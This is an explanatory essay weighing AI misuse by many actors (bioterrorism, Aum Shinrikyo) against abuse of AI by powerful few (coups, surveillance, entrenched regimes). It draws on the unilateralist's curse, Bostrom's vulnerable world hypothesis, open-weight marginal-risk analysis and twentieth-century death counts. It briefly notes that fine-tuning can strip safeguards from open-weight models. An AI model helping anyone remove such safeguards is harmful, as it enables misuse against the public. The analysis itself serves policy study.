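# Weighing AI misuse by many actors against abuse of AI by a powerful few

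## The two risks and what a comparison of them needs

Many-actor misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when any of many individuals or small groups deliberately cause harm with a dangerous capability they gained through AI. Few-actor abuse occurs when a government, company or small group that controls AI uses it to seize, extend or keep power over others. In both cases the AI does what its user wants, so accidents and AI systems that escape human control are separate subjects. Researchers, forecasters and governments have tried to work out which danger is larger, largely because a measure against one can make the other worse.

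The standard example of many-actor misuse is an AI system that helps a group like Aum Shinrikyo get past the steps it got wrong when trying to make biological weapons. Aum, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, made a serious effort to produce such weapons and failed. An example of few-actor abuse is an elected head of government who uses AI to stage a self-coup (taking powers that the constitution withholds) and then to watch the population more closely than any human police force could. The regime is entrenched if elections, courts and protest can no longer remove it.

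Both dangers are commonly called "misuse", and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects to using one word for both. He argues that it can mean weak actors gaining capabilities that help attackers more than defenders, or already powerful actors gaining far more power over everyone else. These dangers need different remedies. A company can train its model to refuse questions about pathogens, or remove dangerous knowledge from the training data, but neither step does much against the head of the company or a government that takes over the model, because they decide what the model refuses. For protection against them, Shlegeris looks to transparency, which makes a small conspiracy harder to hide, and to security against insiders. He worries that people defend work on misuse with the narrow claim that it keeps weapons from terrorists, then take credit for dealing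 with misuse as a whole.

Some readers thought his distinction was too sharp. They argued that a chief executive plotting a takeover would need a version of the model without refusals, and that a company can guard that version. This seems right, but such guards would do little to stop a government that uses AI to watch dissidents under its ordinary authority.

### Why access ties the two together

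If fewer people can use the most capable systems, fewer people can attempt mass harm with them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a policy on this reasoning. They want states to track advanced AI chips much as they track uranium, guard the files that make up the strongest models, and have AI companies detect and block malicious users. The aim is to keep terrorists and small pariah states from getting weapons. But they also warn that a state with a monopoly on the strongest AI might use it to build an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

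*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) states the tension more directly: releasing powerful models gives more actors a chance to misuse them, while keeping the models in few hands risks a massive concentration of power. The paper also counts concentration of power as "misuse", the usage Shlegeris complains about. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of how research on AI safety and AI ethics relate, quotes a 2019 paper by Whittlestone and Ovadya that already weighed malicious use against concentration of power when considering what to publish.

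In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez describe a debate that had split into two entrenched camps by June 2026. One camp wants tight limits on access because bad actors could use frontier models to disrupt society. The other regards the safety case, sincere or not, as a way for a few laboratories to shut out competitors, and values open models as a counterweight. Asawa and Gonzalez accept both concerns. They also see a problem with the evidence, because the laboratories that know most about what their models can do may also profit from rules that restrict everyone else. They propose independent public-interest institutions with access to frontier knowledge, as a middle course between secrecy and unrestricted release. If such institutions worked, the trade-off between the two risks would be less severe than either camp supposes.

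Power can also be concentrated without being abused. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not establish a catastrophe, so someone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. An estimate of abuse by a few actors therefore needs the probability that power will gather in few hands and the probability that, if it does, its holders will misuse it without being stopped.

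### Expected harm

The word "risk" has several meanings, and two of them can rank the same pair of dangers differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the probability of an unwanted event from its expectation value, which is the probability multiplied by some measure of severity, often the number of deaths. For a danger with several possible outcomes, the expected harm is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its harm.

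In a hypothetical ten-year period, a small group has a 10% chance of carrying out an attack that kills 10,000 people, and a faction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seizing a country and killing 10 million.

- Attack: 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 expected deaths
- Seizure of power: 0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths

The attack is a thousand times likelier, and the expected harm is the same.

This equality is fragile. Past attacks might help us estimate the 10%, but we could not use any historical record to distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 1,000, the seizure of power would cause ten times as many expected deaths as the attack. Real dangers also have more than one possible outcome. Suppose the small group has a further 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills 100 million. That adds 1,000 expected deaths and doubles the total. Statisticians call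 a spread of event sizes heavy-tailed when rare, very large events account for much of the total harm.

### What a comparison must fix

A comparison of the two risks first needs a period, which can limit either when an event begins or when its harm occurs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a survey that takes experts through repeated rounds of judgment), covers 2025 to 2030. An engineered epidemic in 2029 might cause most of its deaths within a year or two. A dictatorship founded in 2029 would do nearly all of its harm after 2030, so counting only the harm within the period would make abuse by a powerful few look small.

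The unit of harm matters at least as much. A regime might hold 50 million people under total surveillance for 20 years and kill few of them. That harm is close to nothing if measured in deaths, but it amounts to a billion years of life without freedom. Comparing the regime with a terrorist attack requires deciding how many such years are as bad as one death, and data can't settle that. Measuring harm in money doesn't solve the problem, since a repressive state can be rich. In the Delphi study, experts score severity out of 5, so each has to make the conversion privately. The study's entry for power centralisation is also about power and resources gathering in few hands and increasing inequality, which could happen without anyone using AI to seize or keep power.

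A comparison also needs the number of actors behind each risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, sorts the people who might exploit a freely downloadable model into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. One professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and republish it, after which ordinary users need no skill to run the unsafe version. Far more people may therefore be able to misuse a model than to modify it. However, the largest models need a great deal of computing power to run, which keeps many would-be users out. The actors to count for few-actor abuse are the governments, companies and insiders with real control over a powerful system, who are few but can each do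 much more.

Reversibility is how likely a society is to undo or recover from a harm, and how soon. Nobody can bring back the victims of an attack, but their society usually survives and rebuilds. A dictatorship might fall in five years or, if it has entrenched itself, last indefinitely. Policy choices also differ in reversibility. As Tse and colleagues observe, a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't close it again. So a cautious person has reason to worry about an irreversible outcome on each side, whether an open release or an entrenched dictatorship.

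A comparison must also specify whether it measures total risk or the change that a policy makes. Suppose many-actor misuse carries 1,000 expected deaths and few-actor abuse carries 5,000, and a proposed limit on access would lower the first figure by 300 and raise the second by 100. Few-actor abuse is the larger risk, but the limit would still save 200 expected lives overall. A government deciding on access therefore needs to know how the policy would change each risk, not just which risk is larger. Those changes depend on the details of the policy. The Delphi study collected ratings with and without "pragmatic mitigations", but it acknowledges that different experts may have imagined different packages of measures.

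### Open-weight models and marginal risk

Much of the argument over access concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn inputs into outputs. Open-weight models are often not fully open source, because developers keep the training data and code private. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code are available without restrictions. A developer can also widen access in stages. Tse and colleagues describe the release of GLM-5.3, in which vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the full weights came out only after safety evaluations.

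Open weights naturally worry anyone concerned with misuse by many actors. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer see who uses the model or for what. Users can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, or training it a little further on examples they choose. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one will find a copy elsewhere.

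The same features make open weights attractive to people who fear abuse by a powerful few. Tse and colleagues list the diffusion of power among the benefits, because more countries and organisations can study, adapt and govern the technology without permission from a few firms. But open weights may not diffuse power very far. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that open models can increase competition in some markets but are unlikely to reduce concentration in the markets for computing and specialised chips. A group that has a frontier model's weights but lacks the computers to run it at scale is a weak check on a government that has both.

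Marginal risk is the risk that a release or policy adds beyond what would exist without it. Kapoor and colleagues give a procedure for estimating it for open models. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then establishes how much of that threat already exists and what defences are in place. After that, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the threat, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The existing level of threat matters because an open model may give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics when the same information is already on the internet. In that case, the model's accuracy alone is weak evidence of added danger.

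Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. In their own trial analyses, they judged the marginal risk of open models considerable for fake sexual images of real people and low for the automated discovery of software flaws. They made the second judgment in February 2024, when they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the discovery of flaws with open models. In June 2026, Asawa and Gonzalez wrote that newly announced models had demonstrably improved people's ability to find such flaws. This makes the 2024 baseline a poor guide, though it does not by itself show that open models pose a high marginal risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones.

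Marginal reasoning can miss risk that builds up over successive releases. Each new model may add little to what the last one made possible, but Bengio and colleagues warn that these small additions can compound. If each of 20 releases raises the probability of an attack by 5% over the previous level, the final probability is about 2.7 times the original, even though no single increase seemed alarming.

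Kapoor and colleagues say that their procedure cannot weigh the benefits of openness against its risks, and that it leaves out the harm of not releasing a model. Most of the risk of abuse by a powerful few falls in that omitted part. Work of this kind estimates the risk of misuse by many actors step by step, but treats the concentration of power as a lost benefit, described in a paragraph and given no number. Its estimates of marginal risk, whether low or high, therefore cover only misuse.

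### Cases that fit neither description

The two definitions each combine a fact about access with a fact about aims, and the combinations can come apart.

| | Aim is mass harm | Aim is power over others |
|---|---|---|
| Many people have the capability | Many-actor misuse | A small group stages a coup with AI that anyone can download |
| Few people have the capability | A state attacks another country with a bioweapon | Few-actor abuse |

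How to classify the mixed cases depends on the purpose of the comparison. In a count of deaths from biological attack, a state that designs a bioweapon with its own AI belongs with terrorists. For a decision about public access, it belongs with abuse by a powerful few, because limits on what the public can download would not stop it. The coup by a small group belongs with misuse by many actors for that decision, because those limits would make it harder. An analyst who assumes that narrow access makes every AI-assisted coup more likely would get the direction of the effect wrong in this case.

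Some real cases are even harder to classify as misuse by many or abuse by a few. Bengio and colleagues report that state-associated groups are using AI tools in cyber operations. The evidence comes from AI companies' security analyses, which suggests that these government-backed groups used commercial services open to many other customers. Theft also blurs the division, since a thief could strip the safeguards from a closed model and pass copies on, and access would go from narrow to wide without anyone having chosen it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

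## How the chance of catastrophe grows with the number of actors

Access can also widen because one developer among several, not necessarily a reckless one, releases a model that the others would have kept closed. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that people who all want what is best for everyone will still do too many harmful things if each of them can act alone, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done the same, and only one of them had to think that a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

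In the model, several people each estimate the value of an act, and each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. Anyone whose estimate is positive goes ahead. Suppose the act is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One person acts wrongly only if their error exceeds 1, which happens about 16% of the time. With five people judging independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84^5, or about 42%, so at least one acts about 58% of the time. Nobody is selfish or biased towards action, and the average of the five estimates would usually be close to the truth. But whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the truth in larger groups.

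The curse is strongest when the act's harms and benefits are fairly close. If the true value is −3, one person gets it wrong about once in 740 times, and the chance that at least one of five people does is less than 1%. With about 1,000 people, the chance rises to 74%. So a handful of AI companies are unlikely to release a plainly disastrous model through honest error, but they could easily release one whose harms only slightly outweigh its benefits.

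### Deferring to the group

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, under which people acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. The obvious first step is to talk to the others who could act. If the five people in the example pooled their estimates and acted on the average, they would go wrong about 1% of the time. But they may not know who else could act, and the discussion might spread dangerous information.

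Someone who can't consult the others can still allow for the curse, as a careful bidder at an auction bids low because the winner has probably overestimated the prize. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious to be when the true values of possible acts are normally distributed around zero. A person who knows that three others could take the same action should act only if they estimate its value at above 1. If all four follow this rule in the example, the chance of a wrong act falls from about 50% to 9%.

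People can also keep their own opinions but let a law, a custom or a vote decide what they do. A majority vote among the five would approve the harmful act about 3% of the time. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would lower the chance of the act to 16%. American microbiologists took a similar approach in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. They resumed under guidelines from the Asilomar conference of 1975.

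It isn't obvious who should get a vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of the three agents able to act are in favour, but almost all of the millions of people who would live with the result are against. They also note that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who didn't prepare to act because they thought the project too dangerous. Under such a vote, an AI company that refused to build a frontier model would have no say in whether others release theirs.

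A deeper objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might have made history worse, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing that punishment, lost funding and loyalty already discourage dissent, so another reason to conform would slow progress generally. It also argues that where the danger is grave, as with weapons technology, the harms are widely understood and well-meaning people acting alone are at most a small part of the problem. Bostrom and colleagues can accept much of this, because a bias towards action may exist and still do good in a society that suppresses dissent too strongly.

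In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) thinks institutions often manage the curse already. A researcher who passes on a doubtful drug candidate does little harm, because later trials can catch the side effects. He expects the curse to matter where society has no such filter, such as when harms are rare and extreme, regulation is weak, or the technology is new. He thinks future AI meets all three conditions. This seems right for open-weight releases, since the developer can't recall the model if later tests reveal problems.

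Ellsberg's case is also relevant to abuse by a powerful few. An employee who reveals that the head of an AI company is preparing to seize power may be acting against most colleagues' judgment. A general rule of conformity would discourage that employee as well as the reckless publisher.

### People who intend the harm

None of these remedies restrains someone who wants to cause a disaster. If each of n people has an independent probability p of carrying out a catastrophic attack in a given year, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1%, the results are:

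| People able to attack | Expected attacks a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

The algebra is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, but here each actor's probability p comes from motive and ability rather than from honest errors that actors could reduce by talking to each other.

While n × p is small, doubling the number of people roughly doubles the risk. Beyond about 1,000 people in this example, the chance of at least one attack levels off, but the expected number of attacks keeps growing. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 people raises the yearly risk by a little over half if a single attack would end civilisation, but it raises expected deaths tenfold if each attack kills 10,000 people.

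In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what happens if technology keeps increasing the number of people who can do enormous damage. He hypothesises that some future set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

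Bostrom's main thought experiment supposes that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Nearly everyone would choose not to use one, but a few people would destroy a city out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would help destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. They could destroy civilisation without cooperating if each of them destroyed one city. A weapon that is harder to make can pose the same danger if each use does more damage. Five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear bomb might not threaten civilisation, but they would if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions.

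Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to use a destructive new weapon would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because we know so little about how destructive the weapon would be. Devastating civilisation might take one willing user, or ten, or a thousand, or ten thousand. Halving the number of willing users helps only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one, and a factor of two covers only a small part of that range. If we are this uncertain, halving the number of people with access to a dangerous capability also does little, but cutting it a hundredfold might do a lot.

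Bostrom's general remedy for weapons of this kind is surveillance good enough to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an attack. He sketches a society in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He admits that such a system could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and that building it carries some risk of totalitarianism even if nobody intends that. He suggests the risk might be worth accepting, but he doesn't estimate either danger, so his argument can't show that it is. In an early response, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is moving towards easy mass destruction and warns against relying too much on governance.

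### Putting numbers on the danger

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses nearly the same formula to ask how long a civilisation can survive once many of its members could end it. One of his aims was to explain why astronomers find no sign of other civilisations. In his model, E people, groups or states each control a means of ending civilisation, each has probability P of using it in a given year, and the first use always succeeds. The chance of surviving y years is then (1 − P)^(E × y), and the median survival time is about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

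To gauge E, Sotos searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He says far fewer people were engineering organisms, but thinks a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000. With E at that level and P at one in 10 million, the risk of civilisation ending would reach 1% in about ten years. He also imagines a million hospital workers routinely writing genetic programs for viruses that treat patients. Even if P were then one in a billion, civilisation's median survival time would be only about 700 years.

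These two cases carry the same risk, because E × P is 0.001 in both. The product would also be 0.001 for two national leaders who each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending civilisation in a given year. Sotos puts E for nuclear weapons at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. Having more actors raises the risk only if P falls proportionally less than E rises.

Sotos has evidence that bears on E, the number of people with the means to end civilisation, but he assumes P, the chance per year that any one of them does so. If all 180,000 repeat authors had the means and P were one in 10 million, the median survival time would be about 39 years. If P were one in a billion, it would be about 3,900 years. His headline result, that human civilisation has a median survival time of decades to centuries, therefore depends on a value of P that nobody has measured.

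The expected time to disaster also depends on how disaster is defined. Sotos reports an earlier model by Cooper in which 10 billion people each have a 1 in 10 million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. Cooper found a mean of 8,000 years before extinction. But those figures imply about 1,000 releases in the first year, so most people would presumably die long before then.

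### How well the formula fits real attackers

The simple formula uses the same p for everyone. But the most determined people probably work hardest to get a dangerous capability, and those who gain it later, because AI has made it easy, may have much less desire to use it. Suppose ten determined groups each have a 1% chance of attacking in a given year, which gives a total risk of 9.6%. Adding 10,000 ordinary users who each have a 1 in 10 million chance raises the total by about 0.1 percentage points. Applying the groups' 1% to all 10,010 actors would make an attack seem practically certain.

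Selection could also work the other way. People who can engineer pathogens today have usually spent years in laboratories among colleagues who might notice something wrong, and AI could give those skills to people nobody has vetted. Which effect is stronger depends on how many people want to cause mass casualties.

That number can also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilisation. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who loses her father to the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but the mechanism is plausible. If it is real, oppressive surveillance would create some attackers even as it stopped others, and abuse by a powerful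 few would add to the risk of misuse by many.

The assumption that people act independently is also questionable. Suppose 1,000 people belong to ten movements of 100, and the members of each movement either all attack or all refrain. With p still at 0.1%, the chance of at least one attack in a year falls from 63% to 1%. The expected number of attacks is still one a year, because the rare year with any attacks has at least 100. Correlation matters a great deal if one attack would end civilisation, but much less if the harm from each attack adds up. Imitation can also raise p itself. Bostrom thinks destruction of this kind would become more likely once one attack had put the idea in everybody's mind.

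Wider access also helps defenders. If 10,000 people would each have a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a year when nobody opposes them, defences that stop 99% of otherwise successful attacks cut the yearly risk of at least one successful attack to about 9.5%. Cutting it to 1% would require stopping 99.9%. Sotos doubts that defence against engineered disease can keep up, because defenders must detect an outbreak, identify the agent, develop a remedy and perhaps make billions of doses before the disease takes hold. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are similarly pessimistic because biological weapons look much easier to build than to defend against. Neither work measures the balance between attack and defence, which could also be different for software, where one repair can protect many machines within days.

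The hardest problem is estimating p. Suppose 1,000 people had a capability for 20 years and none of them used it. Those 20,000 person-years without an attack would still be statistically compatible with a p of about 0.015% a year. If a million people then gained the capability, that p would mean about 150 attacks a year, but the same record would also be compatible with no attacks at all.

Sotos says his survival times are a best case, because they would be shorter if P varied around its average. This is true if P varies from person to person. But if everyone has the same P and we don't know what it is, averaging over the possible values makes survival more likely. Suppose 1,000 people share the same P, which is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2%. The average is 0.1%, but the chance of an attack in the coming year is about 43%, compared with 63% if we knew P was 0.1%.

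### Rivals for power

The formula fits few-actor abuse less well. Bostrom observes that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear first strike wouldn't be very alarming if only one in a million such actors would choose to. The danger comes when ordinary governments have strong reasons to strike, such as fear that a rival will strike first. When the actors are few and their incentives are bad, p can be large, and their number is a poor guide to the risk. Changing the aims of a few governments could then help a great deal, whereas a campaign against mass-casualty terrorism would have to reach almost every potential attacker.

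More rivals might mean more attempts to seize power, but each attempt would meet more resistance. Suppose a single company controls the strongest AI, has a 5% chance of attempting a takeover in a decade, and would succeed 80% of the time. The risk of a successful takeover is 4%. Now suppose five companies have comparable systems and each is just as likely to try. The chance of at least one attempt rises to 23%. If the other four would defeat nine attempts out of ten, the chance of a successful takeover falls to about 2.5%, but if they would defeat only half, it rises to about 12%. Rivals therefore reduce the risk only if they are good at stopping one another. Their struggle could also cause a war, a risk this calculation leaves out.

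Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, rate the risks of four possible futures for AI. They rate the risk of misuse low, and the risk of lasting authoritarian rule or some other harmful lock-in high, if the United States government centralises development and seeks control over AI worldwide. They rate misuse high and lock-in medium if private companies go on competing under light regulation. These are judgments without probabilities attached, but in these two futures they expect the familiar trade-off, in which centralising AI lowers the risk of misuse and raises the risk of lock-in. They rate misuse low, lock-in medium and the risk of war high in a third future, where states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects.

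Seizing power is harder when the plan needs many people to cooperate. Bostrom and colleagues point out that their model also works in reverse, when any member of a group can spoil an undertaking. If a coup needs 100 officers and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them go along is 0.6%. If AI does enough of the work that the plotters need only ten officers, that chance rises to 60%. Real coups can survive some refusals, and officers watch what others do before they choose, so the actual increase could be much smaller.

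## Deaths caused by states and by non-state attackers since 1900

The probabilities in these models are mostly assumptions, but there are historical counts of deaths. By most counts, governments have killed far more civilians than terrorists have. The best-known count is in *20th Century Democide*, the first chapter of political scientist R. J. Rummel's 1994 book *Death by Government*. Rummel concluded that governments murdered almost 170 million people from 1900 to 1987, more than four times the about 38.5 million who died in battle.

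### How Rummel reached his totals

"Democide" is Rummel's word for murder by government. The genocide scholar Harff (2017) explains in *The Comparative Analysis of Mass Atrocities and Genocide* that it is much broader than genocide, because the victims need not belong to a group that the killers want to destroy. Democide includes prisoners worked to death and people who starve because their government caused or ignored a famine. It excludes soldiers who die in war and civilians who die in attacks on military targets. Rebels and warlords count as governments if they control territory.

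Rummel gathered over 8,100 estimates from more than a thousand sources, covering 219 regimes and groups. For each regime, he added up the lowest estimates for its massacres, camps and campaigns, then did the same with the highest. He thought the true toll was very unlikely to lie outside these two sums. He then picked a figure within the range that he considered prudent, and added up these figures to get the world total. For Communist China from 1949 to 1987, his range was 6 million to 103 million, and he picked 35 million. He thought the true world total could conceivably be near 360 million.

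Three regimes account for 70% of Rummel's total of 174 million deaths for the whole century: the Soviet Union (about 62 million), the Chinese Communists (about 39 million, including people they killed before they took power), and Nazi Germany (about 21 million). The Khmer Rouge killed the largest share of their own people, over 31% of Cambodians in under four years. Democracies committed far less democide, nearly all of it against foreigners in wartime, mainly by bombing German and Japanese cities.

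Rummel later raised the century's total to 262 million by making two changes, which he lists on a web page also called *20th Century Democide*. One added 38 million deaths from the Chinese famine of 1958–1962. He had left the famine out because he believed that Mao had been misinformed about it and had changed course on learning the truth. A biography of Mao by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday changed Rummel's mind, and he wrote in a letter that Mao had known from the beginning and hadn't cared. The letter appears in Marginal Revolution's *Democide* (2005), a post on an economics blog. Rummel's own estimate of the famine's toll had been 27 million, but he adopted the biographers' higher figure along with their account of Mao's intentions.

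The other change added 50 million deaths in European colonies, where Rummel had previously counted 870,000. Spencer (2005), in *Democide and Democracy*, reports that Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* led Rummel to look again at the Congo. Other authors had estimated the losses there at between 3 million and over 21 million. Rummel reasoned that forced labour must have been deadly in other African and Asian colonies too, and made a rough guess of 50 million for all of them. This is the weakest part of the total. Some of the Congo estimates measure a fall in population, which can include births that never happened, and many of the deaths came before 1900.

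The Congo is still relevant to abuse by a powerful few because King Leopold II owned it privately until 1908 and exploited it through companies with local monopolies, while Belgium itself had an elected parliament. Rummel concluded that a democracy can contain pockets of nearly absolute power if the people in charge keep the public from learning what they do.

### Disputes over the count

Rummel took estimates from partisan sources because he wanted the extremes of each range, and he assumed that exaggerations and understatements would tend to cancel out. Dulić (2004) tested this approach on Communist Yugoslavia in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*. He found that Rummel had relied largely on hearsay and claims by highly biased authors, and that demographic research pointed to far fewer killings than Rummel's middle estimate.

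Averaging low and high estimates can inflate a death toll. If 100,000 people died, a cautious author might say 80,000 and a propagandist 2 million, which gives an average of about a million. No low estimate can offset the propagandist's, since nobody can claim fewer than zero deaths. Yugoslavia contributes only about a million deaths to Rummel's total, so the error there hardly affects it. The same error for the Soviet Union or China would affect the total a great deal, and Dulić raises that possibility without testing it.

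Harff also thinks that Rummel almost always chose numbers near the highest guesses. But she defends him against specialists who object to global counts, arguing that few killers keep accurate records and nobody can compile precise worldwide data. Her own estimates for Cambodia show how much such figures can change. She first used 1.9 to 3 million deaths under the Khmer Rouge, then lowered that range after finding a CIA demographic study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million.

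The dispute over the Chinese famine concerns intent as well as numbers. China Law & Policy's *Book Review* of a later history of the famine notes that some academics question the accuracy of the biography that persuaded Rummel. The journalist Jasper Becker reports that prominent experts such as the economist Justin Yifu Lin have blamed mismanagement. If these experts are right, the famine's 38 million deaths should be subtracted from the total.

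Intent may matter less to someone who worries about concentrated power in general, because Mao's policies caused the famine whether or not he intended the deaths, and few people could have stopped him. Spencer cites Amartya Sen and Jean Drèze's claim that famines never occur in democracies. But a famine caused by a blunder is closer to an accident than to abuse by a powerful few.

Other scholars have produced lower totals, partly by counting fewer kinds of death. The historian Daniel Goldhagen, quoted by Loewenstein, conservatively estimates that mass murder killed 83 million people in the twentieth century, or 127 million with deliberate famines, and says the toll could be 175 million or more. Harff and Ted Gurr counted at most 16 million victims of genocide and politicide (killing people for their political affiliation) between the Second World War and the late 1980s. Rummel objected that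 this was less than half the number of deaths he attributed to the Chinese Communists alone.

### Terrorism and Aum Shinrikyo

Most long-run figures for terrorism come from the Global Terrorism Database, maintained by the START research consortium at the University of Maryland. The database begins in 1970 and, according to Our World in Data's *Terrorism deaths* (2026), excludes state terrorism but includes attackers who die in their own attacks. The data company Knoema used it to count more than 310,000 deaths from 1970 through 2014. The University of Maryland (2020) reports that the yearly toll peaked at over 44,000 in 2014 and had fallen to about 20,300 by 2019. If the yearly tolls from 2015 to 2021 were mostly between those two figures, the total from 1970 through 2021 is roughly half a million.

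These numbers have problems too. START changed how it collected reports, and warns that comparing 2011 directly with 2012 probably overstates the increase in deaths. Its overview of 2019, START (2020), describes the figures as conservative for places with little unbiased news coverage, such as Syria and Yemen.

The deadliest terrorist attack, on 11 September 2001, killed 2,977 people besides the 19 hijackers. That is well under 1% of the half million. Most deaths come from frequent small attacks, and in 2019 the average attack killed between two and three people.

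The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to kill on a much larger scale. At its height it had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, including trained scientists, and estimates of its assets run as high as $1 billion. It worked on biological weapons from about 1990. Members released what they thought was botulinum toxin around Tokyo, and in 1993 they sprayed anthrax bacteria from a rooftop there. Neighbours complained about the smell, but there are no known cases of illness. The anthrax was a harmless strain of the kind vets use in vaccines.

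The cult's chemical weapons did kill people, though far fewer than it intended. It built a factory to make sarin by the tonne, but the factory never worked as planned. Using smaller batches, the cult killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 14 in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands. A month after the subway attack, Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb he had prepared with one main accomplice.

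In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army laboratory, had sent them alone, though he died before any trial. If so, one expert with good material did more harm with anthrax than Aum, a wealthy cult. This suggests that Aum lacked expertise rather than money, and AI might supply such expertise.

### The ratio of state to non-state deaths

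Half a million deaths in 52 years is roughly 10,000 a year. The first four ratios in the table below assume that terrorists killed at this rate throughout the period covered by each count of deaths caused by states. This probably overstates deaths from terrorism before 1970, because more than half of the deaths that Knoema counted came after 1999, although some earlier deaths may have gone unreported.

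The last ratio uses the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which applies the same definition to states and non-state groups. Eck and Hultman (2007) introduced its data on one-sided violence, meaning the direct and deliberate killing of civilians by a government or an organised armed group. The data start in 1989. *Organized violence 1989–2022, and the return of conflict between states* (2023) explains that UCDP includes only cases with at least 25 deaths in a calendar year.

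| State deaths | Non-state deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 262 million: Rummel's revised democide total, 1900–1999 | 1 million, from terrorism | about 260 to 1 |
| 174 million: Rummel's earlier total, 1900–1999 | 1 million, from terrorism | about 170 to 1 |
| 83 million: Goldhagen's mass murder total without famine, twentieth century | 1 million, from terrorism | about 80 to 1 |
| 16 million: Harff and Gurr's genocide and politicide total, 1945–1987 | 430,000, from terrorism | about 40 to 1 |
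| 977,000: UCDP's civilians killed by governments in civil wars, to 2022 | 529,000, killed by rebels | about 1.8 to 1 |

Much of the difference comes from the years covered. UCDP's records begin after Stalin, Hitler and Mao, and the Rwandan genocide of 1994 accounts for much of the government death toll they record. The Polynational War Memorial, a website that compiles casualty figures, gives UCDP's low and high counts for Rwanda as 176,040 and 806,830. Subtracting half a million deaths for Rwanda would leave about 477,000 people killed by governments, fewer than were killed by rebels.

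UCDP leaves out famine deaths and killings in custody, so it would miss most deaths in a system like the Soviet labour camps. Its ratio is therefore a poor guide to how many people a totalitarian state might kill.

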